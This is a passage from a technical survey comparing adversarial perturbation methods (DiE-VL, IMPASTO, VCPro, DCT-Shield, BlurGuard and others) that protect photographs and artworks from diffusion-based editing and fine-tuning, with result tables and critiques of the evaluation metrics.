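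For each chosen layer l, which has weight α_l, the method averages the cosine similarities at matching positions, once over the image tokens and once over the instruction tokens that follow them. The perturbation can change the instruction tokens' vectors because those tokens attend to the image.

The optimisation runs for 3,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It samples from 60 combinations of system prompts and instructions, more often choosing those for which the similarity is still high. It also varies the image size and applies compression.

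The same protected images were then tested on both editors, with 200 tasks whose instructions had not been used in the optimisation. An AI model scored how well each output carried out the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 10. EditShield is an earlier method that shifts the latent. NullEdit steers the vision-language model towards the hidden vectors it produces when the instruction asks for no change.

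| Method | Instruction score, Step1X-Edit | Instruction score, Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 8.85 | 9.29 |
| AdvDM | 8.15 | 9.16 |
| EditShield | 8.78 | 9.29 |
| DeContext | 6.94 | 8.49 |
| NullEdit | 5.70 | 8.42 |
| DiE-VL | 1.10 | 2.39 |

The loss's effectiveness also depends on which layers of the vision-language model it targets. In a smaller test, targeting only the final layer, which provides the vectors that the denoiser receives, gave scores of 5.37 and 6.07. Adding one middle layer lowered them to 2.23 and 3.40. As with AtkPDM, a loss that included a layer deeper inside the network was more effective than one measured only at the output.

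AdvDM's protection scored low, but *DiE-VL* computed its perturbations, like EditShield's, against Step1X-Edit's encoder alone. The result therefore doesn't test the denoiser's training loss or show that every loss on the denoiser fails with these editors. DeContext did act inside the denoiser, but it aimed to remove the person's likeness from the output, even if the editor still followed the instruction. For example, an edit that adds glasses but shows a stranger's face no longer harms the photo's owner. On Step1X-Edit, DeContext's outputs resembled the original person slightly less than DiE-VL's did, with an ISM of 0.33 against 0.37 where the detector found a face.

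Still, the results show a gap in losses built on a denoiser. If the gradient runs only through the denoiser and the encoder, PGD treats the vectors from the vision-language model as fixed and does not optimize the perturbation to change them. These vectors can then still give the editor usable information about the picture and the instruction, even if the latent is damaged. To close the gap, an owner would have to pass the gradient through the vision-language model as well, or attack that model directly.

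An image owner can attack the vision-language model directly without access to the denoiser, and one protected image can work on several editors. But both editors in the test use Qwen2.5-VL, the model that DiE-VL attacked, so the experiment shows transfer only between denoisers that share a vision-language model. A perturbation may fail on an editor that uses a different one. DiE-VL is also slow, taking 585 seconds per image compared with 52 for AdvDM.

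## Keeping the perturbation hard to see and natural

Most of the methods so far constrain the perturbation only with an ℓ∞ budget. This doesn't guarantee that the perturbation will be hard to see or look natural, and it can have one property without the other. An extra cloud in a photograph would look natural but be easy to see. A faint regular pattern can be hard to see but is unnatural, and a program that analyses the image's frequencies will detect it.

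### What the budget leaves open

Suppose a photograph shows trees under a clear sky, and the budget lets each pixel value change by up to 8 levels. Neighbouring pixel values in the sky may differ by only one or two levels. PGD raises some of them by 8 and lowers others by 8, so neighbours can then differ by about 16, and the sky looks grainy. The same change is hard to see among the leaves, where neighbours already differ by 50 levels. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this difference between smooth and textured areas.

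The budget is an equally poor measure of naturalness. Suppose we brighten a picture of a plain wall by 8 levels everywhere, or add a checkerboard that alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel. Both changes use the whole budget and give the same PSNR. The brighter wall still looks like an ordinary photograph. The checkerboard may blend into an even grey from a distance, but all its energy is at the highest frequency the picture can contain, where ordinary photographs have very little.

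### A smaller budget or a perceptual penalty

The simplest remedy keeps the loss L and lowers the limit:

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ η′, with η′ < η

This weakens the perturbation everywhere, including among the leaves, where nobody would have seen the full change. A penalty can be more selective. Glaze uses one based on LPIPS, and Ahn and colleagues' method, IMPASTO, weights the change at each pixel:

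maximise L(x + δ) − ‖M ⊙ δ‖_p over δ

The map M is near 1 where people would most easily notice a change and near 0 where they would hardly notice one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. M is a weighted average of five estimates of the smallest visible change, based on brightness, contrast, spatial frequency, local standard deviation and local entropy. The optimisation adjusts the weights for each artwork. Other penalties limit LPIPS and low-frequency changes, and a final term pulls the picture's CLIP vector towards that of the text "Noise-free image".

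Ahn and colleagues added these parts to PhotoGuard and fine-tuned a model on the protected paintings with DreamBooth. DISTS measures the perceptual distance between the protected and original images, so lower is better. A higher FID between the generated pictures and the original paintings means stronger protection.

| Version of PhotoGuard | DISTS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.212 | 299.1 |
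| Reduced strength | 0.181 | 277.6 |
| Weighted by the visibility map | 0.171 | 286.8 |
| Weighted by a random map | 0.170 | 278.1 |
| Complete IMPASTO | 0.157 | 281.0 |

The random map improved DISTS as much as the real one did, so most of the map's visual benefit comes from weakening the perturbation overall. But the real map retains about 9 more points of FID. The complete method's images also look better than those from PhotoGuard at reduced strength and are protected about equally well. Compared with PhotoGuard at full strength, the complete method loses 18 points of FID and takes 30 seconds per picture instead of 10.

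### The least visible perturbation that still works

Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*, reverse the problem. They reason that once a generated picture is clearly faulty, further damage is of little use to the owner. Their method, VCPro, therefore looks for the smallest visible change D that still reaches a protection threshold α:

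minimise D(x, x + δ) over δ, subject to L′(x + δ) ≥ α and ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ η

To compute D, VCPro removes fine detail from both images with a wavelet transform and takes the squared difference of what remains. With the simplest wavelet, this amounts to comparing averages over 2 × 2 pixel blocks. Brightening the whole wall then counts in full toward D, while the checkerboard adds nothing. VCPro thus moves the perturbation into fine detail, where Mi and colleagues expect people to notice it less.

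They replace the threshold with a Lagrange multiplier c and solve

minimise c · D(x, x + δ) − L′(x + δ) + α over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ η

with c = 0.1 and α = 0.5. This matches the original problem only if c has the right value for the picture. α is a constant and has no effect on the gradient, so with c fixed, a threshold of 5 would give the same perturbation as a threshold of 0.5.

For example, let D = δ² for two pictures, with L′ = 2δ for picture A and L′ = δ for picture B. For L′ to reach the threshold of 0.5, A needs δ = 0.25 and B needs δ = 0.5. Minimising cδ² − L′ gives δ = 1/c for A and δ = 1/(2c) for B. Setting c = 4 is right for A but gives B only δ = 0.125, a quarter of what it needs. A solver could adjust c for each picture until L′ just reached the threshold. With a single fixed c, VCPro behaves like an ordinary penalty method, and some pictures may get too little protection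 or more than they need.

### Restricting the change to chosen regions

VCPro also lets the owner mark the part of the picture that matters, such as a face. One way to use such a mask m is to allow changes only inside it:

maximise L(x + m ⊙ δ) over δ

VCPro instead applies the mask to the residual r and lets the perturbation spread over the whole picture:

L′ = E[ ‖r ⊙ m‖² − ‖r ⊙ (1 − m)‖² ]

Maximising L′ raises the denoiser's error inside the mask and lowers it outside. Mi and colleagues compared the two approaches on VGGFace2 with a budget of 8/255. In the table, FID compares protected images with originals, so a lower score means a less visible perturbation. CLIP-FACE measures the quality of the generated face, so a lower score means stronger protection.

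| Method | FID of protected images | CLIP-FACE, textual inversion | CLIP-FACE, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 96.2 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, masked loss | 68.2 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, masked pixels | 41.3 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| VCPro | 27.0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| VCPro without the term outside the mask | 17.2 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| VCPro, masked pixels | 18.6 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

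Masking the loss made Anti-DreamBooth's perturbation less visible and more effective on faces. Masking the pixels reduced visibility further but protected less well than masking the loss. Mi and colleagues' FID values show that masking the pixels makes the perturbation less visible for both methods, although they write that it makes the perturbation more obvious.

VCPro disrupts the rest of the generated picture less than Anti-DreamBooth does. LIQE, a five-point quality score for the whole generated image, was 3.95 under DreamBooth without protection, 1.03 with Anti-DreamBooth and 2.06 with VCPro. People preferred the look of VCPro's protected images to Anti-DreamBooth's in 88 per cent of comparisons, but preferred the unprotected original to VCPro's version in 64 per cent, so the change was often still visible. Participants recognised 97 per cent of the DreamBooth pictures made from VCPro's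 images as synthetic, but this is weak evidence of protection because the table has no matching figure for pictures made from unprotected photographs.

Restricting the perturbation to a masked region works better for protecting faces than painting styles. When Ahn and colleagues perturbed only the central or facial area of artworks, FID was 260, compared with 299 when they perturbed the whole canvas. Fine-tuning could still learn the style from the untouched parts.

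### Optimising in frequency space

*DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applies PGD to the numbers inside a JPEG file instead of to pixels. AtkPDM+ similarly avoids optimising pixels directly, but it optimises a latent that a decoder turns into pixels. JPEG separates brightness from colour, stores colour at lower resolution, and divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block by 64 coefficients, one for each wave pattern from flat to very fine, then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well.

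If q stands for the rounded numbers and JPEG⁻¹ for turning them back into a picture, the objective is

minimise ‖ℰ(JPEG⁻¹(q + δ))‖ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 1

The loss pulls the encoder's latent towards zero. The perturbation δ is added after rounding because rounding has no useful gradient. If the quantization step is 3 for a coarse pattern and 12 for a fine one, a δ of 1 changes the coarse pattern's coefficient by 3 and the fine pattern's by 12. The change of 12 moves any single pixel value by at most 3 levels, although changes to many coefficients can add up. For a 512 × 512 picture, PGD adjusts 393,216 numbers instead of 786,432.

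Bala and colleagues tested 150 pictures with InstructPix2Pix and gave the other methods a pixel budget of 16/255. Higher ratings mean people found the protected image cleaner or the protection stronger.

| Method | LPIPS of image | PSNR of image | Rating of image | LPIPS of edit | FID of edit | Rating of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.353 | 27.1 | 2.35 | 0.561 | 279 | 3.44 |
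| Mist | 0.362 | 26.6 | 2.12 | 0.534 | 289 | 2.45 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.284 | 28.3 | 3.96 | 0.679 | 337 | 4.16 |
| SDS(−) | 0.335 | 27.8 | 3.65 | 0.681 | 314 | 4.02 |
| DCT-Shield | 0.267 | 27.6 | 4.22 | 0.684 | 316 | 4.35 |

DCT-Shield protects about as well as PhotoGuard and SDS(−) and looks cleaner than either. The PSNR column supports Bala and colleagues' argument that pixel differences are a poor measure of visibility. DCT-Shield's PSNR is only 1 dB higher than Mist's, yet its rating is twice as high. PhotoGuard has a higher PSNR than DCT-Shield but a lower rating.

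The method does not directly limit how far a pixel value can move, and the perturbation's visibility depends on the JPEG quality setting used in the optimisation. A change of a whole quantisation step tends to survive if someone later saves the picture at the same quality or higher. For the perturbation to survive stronger compression, the owner has to choose a lower quality setting, whose larger steps make it more visible.

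### BlurGuard

*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam et al., 2025) argues that a perturbation should be hard to detect by any means, including statistical ones, when the original is unavailable. Anyone who wants to remove the perturbation has only the protected image and some knowledge of what ordinary pictures look like. An ideal purifier would therefore search within the perturbation budget around the protected image and return the most probable picture it found. This search always includes the original, because the perturbation had to stay within the same budget. If the protected image is less probable than the original, the purifier can find a more probable picture by going back to the original. Kim and colleagues conclude that the protected image should be at least as probable as the original.

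This guides the owner but doesn't guarantee protection, because the most probable picture nearby may not be the original, and a purifier might repair the damage by finding some third picture. No one can compute these probabilities exactly, so BlurGuard relies on one statistic that is easy to measure.

That statistic is the radially averaged power spectrum. The program averages the three colour channels and takes the Fourier transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of waves. It groups the waves into rings by frequency, ignoring their direction, and averages their squared size in each ring b to get P_b. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. The penalty is the largest change in any ring, on a logarithmic scale:

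L_freq = max_b | log( P_b(x̂) / P_b(x) ) |

where x̂ is the protected image. Suppose the original has a power of 10,000 in a low-frequency ring and 1 in a high-frequency ring, and a perturbation adds 10 to both. The ratios are 1.001 and 11, and their natural logarithms are 0.001 and 2.4. The penalty is 2.4, entirely because of the high frequencies. Kim and colleagues found that the older methods deviate from natural spectra in the same way.

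BlurGuard reduces these high frequencies by blurring the perturbation, but not the picture. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95 per cent of its height, one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29 per cent, and the finest keeps less than 1 per cent. Leaves can hide finer noise than sky can, so each region r gets its own width:

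x̂ = x + Σ_r M_r ⊙ G(δ; σ_r)

where G is the blur and M_r is the region's mask. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions with Segment Anything, a general segmentation model. The average was 4.7 regions per picture.
2. Fill δ with random noise and adjust the widths σ_r for 50 steps to lower L_freq. More blur generally brings the spectrum closer to the original's, so the number of steps also affects how strong the blur becomes.
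3. Freeze the widths and optimise δ for 100 steps to lower ‖ℰ(x̂)‖² + 10 · L_freq, clipping δ to the budget each time.
4. Blur the final δ region by region and add it to the picture.

Kim and colleagues freeze the blur widths because optimizing the encoder loss would otherwise reduce the blur and let high frequencies back in. They also scale each gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, because taking the sign would add noise that the blur would then have to remove.

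The test used SDEdit with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 80 pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, before and after seven purification methods. The last two columns give the lowest FID after any of the seven methods, and that FID as a fraction of the FID before purification.

| Method | LPIPS of image | SSIM of image | FID of edits, unprocessed | Lowest FID after purification | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
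| PhotoGuard | 0.34 | 0.70 | 202.0 | 92.2 | 45.6% |
| AdvDM | 0.36 | 0.74 | 255.6 | 98.3 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 0.35 | 0.72 | 233.7 | 91.0 | 38.9% |
| Score distillation | 0.30 | 0.74 | 189.0 | 91.5 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 0.21 | 0.93 | 116.2 | 107.9 | 92.9% |

BlurGuard was the least visible method here and kept most of its FID. But it was clearly the weakest before purification, and it leads by only about 10 per cent afterwards. The share of FID kept also doesn't measure how much protection survives, because purification alters a picture and so raises the FID of its edits. PDM-Pure, one of the seven, raised BlurGuard's FID to 149. The paper's tables don't include edits of purified but unprotected pictures, which would show how much of these values comes from purification alone.

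The table above leaves out PSNR because the paper's values are hard to reconcile with those reported elsewhere. For PhotoGuard's edits, Kim and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.68 and a PSNR of 28 dB, while Bala and colleagues report the same LPIPS but a PSNR of 12.5 dB.

BlurGuard's lead was larger for inpainting, where its lowest FID was 163 and the next best method's was 134. However, its perturbation was more visible than AdvDM's, with an LPIPS of 0.11 against 0.06. With textual inversion on artworks, Mist did better after purification, scoring 194 to BlurGuard's 182. BlurGuard took 31 seconds per picture, about as long as AdvDM.

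Matching the spectrum doesn't guarantee that a perturbation is natural, because the spectrum measures how strong each wave is but not where its peaks lie. Scrambling those positions would turn a photograph into cloudy noise with exactly the same spectrum. A detector that looks for edges or repeated shapes could therefore still find a perturbation that minimizes L_freq.

### Patterns that follow the picture

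Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, studied the perturbations that Glaze and Nightshade add to a picture. In the Fourier transform, the added energy lay along directions already strong in the artwork, such as those of its edges and shading. The perturbations thus follow the picture's structure instead of covering it with independent noise. The protected pictures' radial spectra still differed from those of the originals. Glaze raised the spectrum smoothly across all frequencies, while Nightshade produced a larger rise at low frequencies and a sharper one at the highest.

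Martin and colleagues also conclude that the patterns concentrate around edges, strong curvature and lit surfaces, but the evidence is weaker. They blacked out one small patch of the original at a time and measured the average difference between this altered image and the protected one. A blacked-out pixel with a value of 150 contributes about 150 to that difference, while the perturbation contributes only a few levels. The resulting map therefore mostly shows how bright each patch is, and they acknowledge that lighting dominates the map on smooth objects.

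Detectability was measured with LightShed, a neural network trained to reconstruct perturbations from protected images. It flags an image if the reconstruction's entropy, a measure of variation, is above about 0.07. LightShed detected 50.0 per cent of images protected with Glaze, 93.8 per cent with Nightshade and 100 per cent with Nightshade followed by Glaze, so adding a second perturbation made the images easier to detect.

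Martin and colleagues present these as rates for the tools themselves, but the numbers seem to come from a synthetic test. The test combined six masks, six kinds of noise and eight strengths into 288 perturbations of one picture, so each kind of noise was used in 48 of them. The rates match 24, 45 and 48 detections out of 48. They therefore probably describe how often LightShed detected fragments of Glaze and Nightshade noise on one picture, and are weak evidence of how often it would catch protected artworks in general.

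The same test shows that LightShed doesn't measure naturalness directly. It flagged 77 per cent of the pictures with ordinary Gaussian noise, a higher share than with Glaze noise, but none of those with the much smoother noise made by enlarging Gaussian noise four times. Smooth noise may be harder to tell from a picture's own content, as BlurGuard assumes, but LightShed's training on Glaze and Nightshade could also explain the result.

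### Whether naturalness and strength conflict

If nobody processes the protected image, requiring the perturbation to look natural can weaken it but not strengthen it, because the requirement only rules out some of the perturbations within the budget. A larger budget makes the perturbation both stronger and more visible. When Mi and colleagues increased VCPro's budget from 4 to 16 levels, the FID of the protected images rose from 23 to 49, while the quality of the generated pictures fell from 2.55 to 1.84 on LIQE. A human evaluation in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) found the same trade-off between budgets of 10 and 16 levels, and Park and colleagues' TRP loss protected better with every increase in budget.

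A perturbation that stands out statistically is easier to remove by purification. According to *Fragile by Design* (2025), Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations are concentrated in certain frequencies, which makes them easier for people to see and for purifiers to detect, and lets simple low-pass filters remove them. In BlurGuard's ablation, PhotoGuard's loss without the blur or the spectrum penalty had a lowest FID of 92 after purification. Adding the learned blur raised it to 114. Adding the penalty as well lowered it to 108 but raised the protected image's SSIM from 0.69 to 0.93. The blur thus makes the perturbation harder to remove, while the penalty makes it less visible but slightly weaker. Lowering the budget to 4/255 instead of using the penalty gave a similar SSIM of 0.91, but the FID fell to 29.

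A perturbation may also survive in high frequencies. Yang and colleagues argue that diffusion-based purifiers mainly capture the coarse structure of pictures and control fine detail poorly, so a perturbation designed for these purifiers can persist in the fine detail. Kim and colleagues' own DreamBooth test gives this some support. After purification, FID was 128 with Anti-DreamBooth, 138 with a version that concentrates on high-frequency areas, and 146 with Anti-DreamBooth plus BlurGuard. Both changes helped, although they move the perturbation in opposite directions. Low-frequency perturbations still survive JPEG compression and blurring better, so the best choice depends on which kind of purification the owner expects.

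Moving the perturbation into fine detail to hide it from people, as VCPro does, may also make it easier to filter out. Ahn and colleagues compared PhotoGuard with and without IMPASTO at similar image quality and found that IMPASTO's FID advantage shrank from 4.9 to 1.1 points after a blur. If the stated blur width of 0.02 is in pixels, the blur would barely change a picture, so either the value is a misprint or the drop is due to chance.

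How much naturalness matters therefore depends on how likely editors are to purify the picture. Suppose each editor either skips purification or uses the purifier that works best against the given method. By average FID in Kim and colleagues' test, BlurGuard would then beat AdvDM only if more than about 94 per cent of editors purified the picture. This figure overstates AdvDM's advantage, because making an already useless edit worse adds little protection, and AdvDM's perturbation was also far more visible.

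## How the losses compare at equal visibility, after processing and on other models

AdvDM and BlurGuard had the same budget in Kim and colleagues' test, but AdvDM's perturbation was much easier to see. Comparing losses at equal budgets therefore favors those that produce more visible perturbations. The ranking also changes with the task, the measure of failure, any processing before the edit, and the model the editor runs.

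### Equal budgets and equal visibility

Two methods with the same budget can differ in visibility, because one may reach the limit at nearly every pixel and the other at only a few. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compares eight methods at the same budgets on faces from VGGFace2. At 4/255, PSNR was 41.5 dB for MetaCloak and 38.4 dB for Anti-DreamBooth's ASPL, so ASPL's mean squared change was twice as large. ASPL's LPIPS was also nearly twice as high, at 0.121 against 0.064. At 16/255, the two methods were almost equally visible, with LPIPS values of 0.463 and 0.444.

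It is fairer to run each method at several budgets, plot the strength of protection against the LPIPS of the protected images, and compare the methods at the same LPIPS. For example, SimAC, a method related to Anti-DreamBooth that selects which timesteps to attack, protected better than MetaCloak at 4/255. Pictures from models fine-tuned on SimAC's protected images had an FID of 324, compared with 275 for MetaCloak. But SimAC's LPIPS was 0.089, which MetaCloak would need a larger budget to reach. Linear interpolation between MetaCloak's results at 4/255 and 16/255 gives an FID of about 286 at that LPIPS, so nearly a quarter of SimAC's lead comes from its more visible perturbation.

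LPIPS is only one measure of visibility, and others can rank methods differently. In *SPIN*'s tests, the perturbation from PhotoGuard's encoder loss was more visible than AdvDM's by PSNR (31.7 against 33.7 dB, where lower means more distortion) but less visible by LPIPS (0.093 against 0.156). LPIPS also depends on the network that supplies its features. On VGGFace2, Yang and colleagues measured Mist's images at 0.221 and AdvDM's at 0.234 with one common network, but at 0.522 and 0.392 with another, which made Mist the most visible of five methods.

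### Eight methods at four budgets

Ye and colleagues protected four pictures of each of 50 people and 50 artists and fine-tuned a model on each set with DreamBooth. The table shows the results for faces, with output measured at 16/255. FSGM is Le and colleagues' simpler method, which uses a frozen surrogate. Stronger protection should give a higher FID, a lower LIQE (a quality score from 1 to 5) and a higher BRISQUE. The last column is LIQE's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a person.

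| Method | LPIPS of image, 4/255 | LPIPS of image, 16/255 | FID of output | LIQE | BRISQUE | Shows a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 283 | 1.65 | 8.8 | 0.81 |
| AdvDM | 0.080 | 0.430 | 403 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| ASPL | 0.121 | 0.463 | 417 | 1.00 | 8.7 | 0.81 |
| FSGM | 0.120 | 0.412 | 362 | 1.00 | −3.5 | 0.88 |
| SimAC | 0.089 | 0.389 | 393 | 1.01 | 11.4 | 0.54 |
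| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 0.444 | 449 | 1.03 | 10.2 | 0.23 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.068 | 0.433 | 422 | 1.81 | 23.4 | 0.28 |
| Mist | 0.067 | 0.430 | 439 | 1.50 | 20.9 | 0.21 |
| SDS | 0.071 | 0.447 | 443 | 1.60 | 21.2 | 0.27 |

At 16/255, AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist had almost the same LPIPS, so their results can be compared at equal visibility. AdvDM's outputs had the worst possible LIQE score, while PhotoGuard's scored slightly better than outputs made without protection. PhotoGuard and Mist protected images better than AdvDM by FID and the estimate for a person. AdvDM apparently left badly degraded pictures of people, while PhotoGuard and Mist often replaced the person with something else. Someone who wants to be unrecognisable would prefer to be replaced, but Ye and colleagues did not measure similarity to the real face.

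BRISQUE and LIQE scores conflict for several methods. FSGM's outputs have a lower BRISQUE score than the unprotected ones, which should mean that they look better, but their LIQE scores are at the bottom of the scale. BRISQUE probably does not detect this kind of damage.

In Ye and colleagues' comparison, SDS scored close to PhotoGuard and Mist in every column, whereas SDS(−) failed to protect faces in Park and colleagues' test. Ye and colleagues do not say which version of SDS they ran, but the similar scores suggest that, like PhotoGuard and Mist, it pulled the latent towards a target image.

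The paper concludes that no method is best on every measure or at every budget. SimAC did best on several measures at 4/255, and MetaCloak had the highest FID at 12/255 and 16/255. It is less certain that the weakest budget, 4/255, protects pictures at all, because the paper gives two different baseline FIDs for unprotected pictures, 283 in the table of results by budget and 200 in the table of averages. Only SimAC clearly raised FID at 4/255 if the baseline is 283, but all eight methods did if it is 200.

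The results also varied greatly from person to person. Among 50 people whose pictures had no perturbation, the BRISQUE scores of the training pictures and the generated pictures correlated at 0.615. The choice of pictures can therefore affect the outcome considerably, which is a reason for caution about tests with 10 or 20 people.

### Nine baselines and a weaker version of PDM

Park and colleagues compared PDM, their generator trained on the TRP loss, with nine earlier methods at 12/255. PDM's perturbations were the most visible on faces, so the researchers also tested a scaled-down version. Its PSNR was 1.6 dB higher, which corresponds to about 83 per cent of the original strength.

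CAAT fine-tunes part of the cross-attention layers while optimising the perturbation, and RID is a network that produces a perturbation in one pass. Lower face and style scores in the table mean better protection.

| Method | LPIPS, faces | Face score | LPIPS, paintings | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.443 | – | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
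| ACE | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.107 | 0.329 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.221 | 0.311 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| MetaCloak | 0.240 | 0.331 | 0.165 | 0.330 |
| AdvDM | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.359 |
| CAAT | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.142 | 0.351 |
| RID | 0.219 | 0.362 | 0.164 | 0.374 |
| SDS(−) | 0.174 | 0.498 | 0.094 | 0.293 |
| PDM | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| PDM, scaled down | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.207 |

On faces, only SDS(−) was less visible than the scaled-down PDM, and SDS(−) gave no protection. PDM's face score was still little more than half of PhotoGuard's, so its lead does not come from a more visible perturbation. Visibility is matched less exactly on paintings, because PhotoGuard's LPIPS is slightly lower than the scaled-down PDM's. Linear extrapolation from PDM's two results to PhotoGuard's LPIPS gives PDM a style score of about 0.22, still better than PhotoGuard's 0.254.

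Each baseline has only one point on this plot, so the ranking could differ at other levels of visibility. The TRP loss gave only modest protection at 4/255, and its lead might disappear if the perturbation had to be almost invisible.

Mist adds the training loss to the encoder loss, but its results are nearly identical to PhotoGuard's, so the addition apparently contributed nothing in this test.

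MetaCloak ranks very differently in the two comparisons, both of which used a budget of 12/255. Ye and colleagues found that it had the highest FID of eight methods, at 429 compared with 407 for PhotoGuard. Park and colleagues measured an FID of 122 for MetaCloak and 177 for PhotoGuard. The absolute values aren't comparable between the tests, but the order should be comparable if the methods behave consistently. The tests used different faces, and Ye and colleagues fine-tuned with DreamBooth, while Park and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices.

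### Why AdvDM and PhotoGuard change places

In Park and colleagues' tests on faces, AdvDM and PhotoGuard were almost equally visible, but PhotoGuard protected much better, with a face score of 0.151 against AdvDM's 0.345. *SPIN* reports the opposite order for edits with Stable Diffusion 3, where AdvDM made 84 per cent of the edits fail and PhotoGuard's encoder loss made 58 per cent fail.

Liang and Wu's explanation for Mist's results also applies here. Editing leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, which suits AdvDM, while fine-tuning changes them, which suits a loss on the encoder. PhotoGuard also pulls every picture towards the same target. This should matter little when one picture is edited, but a model that trains on four pictures can learn the distortion they share. AdvDM's errors have no common direction, and Park and colleagues found that such errors give little protection even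 when they are large.

The encoder may also matter. Stable Diffusion 3 stores four times as many latent values at each position as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so each one corresponds to only 12 pixel values instead of 48, and a perturbation may build up less. The results for InstructPix2Pix, which uses the older kind of latent, support this. PhotoGuard changed that model's edits more than AdvDM did, with an LPIPS of 0.559 against 0.439, and the success rates were almost equal at 83 and 85 per cent. The difference between editing and personalisation therefore does not fully explain the conflict.

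AdvDM's lead on Stable Diffusion 3 also depended on the instruction. *SPIN* used the original instruction to optimise perturbations for the methods that use text, whereas PhotoGuard's encoder loss uses no text. With five new instructions, the success rates were 68 per cent for AdvDM and 67 per cent for PhotoGuard. AdvDM's perturbation also had a higher LPIPS in this test, so by that measure its original 26-point lead was not at equal visibility.

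None of these experiments isolates the cause. That would require running both losses on editing and fine-tuning with the same base model and at the same LPIPS, and testing PhotoGuard with both shared and separate targets.

### When an edit counts as a failure

With new instructions on Stable Diffusion 3, AdvDM's edits still differed far more from the clean edits than PhotoGuard's did, with a PSNR of 14.4 dB against 19.8 dB. But their success rates were nearly the same, so edits can evidently differ more from the clean ones without being more likely to fail.

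*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the instruction "make her a witch". The clean edit, made from the unprotected photograph, gave the woman heavy witch make-up. Edits of two protected versions gave her features such as a pointed hat instead. Both protections failed, because both edits still turned her into a witch. Yet the edits' PSNRs against the clean edit were 14.5 and 21.3 dB, which makes one protection look much stronger than the other. A diffusion model can carry out an instruction in many ways, so an edit can differ greatly from the clean edit and still follow the instruction.

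Comparing the edit with the prompt avoids this problem but introduces another, because the edit of a protected photograph often matches the prompt at least as well as the clean edit does. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* tested PhotoGuard with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a collection of more than 8,000 captioned photographs, using altered captions as prompts, some close to the original and others far from it. On a score based on CLIP, the protected photograph's edit matched at least as well in 54 per cent of cases for close prompts and 62 per cent for far ones. On a second score, the figures were 62 and 68 per cent. For changes of style, they were 78 and 68 per cent with PhotoGuard, and between 54 and 57 per cent with Mist and Glaze on artworks.

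According to the paper, this happens because a perturbation makes the latent noisier, and the model replaces noisy areas with new content from the prompt. Random Gaussian noise produced the same trend, which fits this explanation.

Several of these percentages are only slightly above half, and they measure how often the match improved or stayed the same, not by how much. A better match can also mean that the model ignored the photograph. For example, one original caption describes a girl going into a cabin, while the far prompt asks for two cats on a couch. A model can follow this prompt well by discarding the girl, and the owner may not mind that. The scores compare the result only with the text, so they don't show how much of the owner's picture remains. The experiment is good evidence that a perturbation doesn't necessarily stop the model from producing an attractive picture, but weaker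 evidence that it helps people misuse the original.

CLIP scores can also fail to reflect the requested change. Dong and colleagues show an example in which the description includes a crown, but the unedited photograph scores higher than an edit that added the crown.

They propose counting failures directly, with the success rate that *SPIN* later adopted. Their own loss, SIFM, has one term for each of the two kinds of failure, damaged pictures and ignored instructions:

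minimise Σ_t ( ‖φ_t(x + δ)‖ − λ · Dist(φ_t(x + δ), φ_t(x)) ) over δ

Here φ_t is an average of features from several layers inside the denoiser at step t. Shrinking these features is meant to damage the picture, and moving them away from their original values is meant to change its content.

The success rate is closer to what the owner wants, but it is hard to interpret without the rate for unprotected pictures, which *SPIN*'s tables lack. If 40 of 100 edits fail without protection and 58 fail with it, the perturbation has added only 18 failures. *SPIN*'s instructions to the AI judges also state that the edit came from a protected image, which might lead them to find more faults. An edit that doesn't follow the editing instruction but still shows the owner in a harmful way counts as a success for the protection, so pictures of people also need a measure of facial similarity.

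### After compression, resizing and regeneration

Websites compress and resize published pictures, and some people try to remove the perturbation. Park and colleagues processed the protected faces of ten people before fine-tuning. The table gives the face scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Unprocessed | JPEG compression | Resizing | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.400 |
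| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.404 | 0.416 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.404 | 0.386 | 0.365 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 | 0.366 | 0.379 |
| CAAT | 0.334 | 0.387 | 0.418 | 0.415 |
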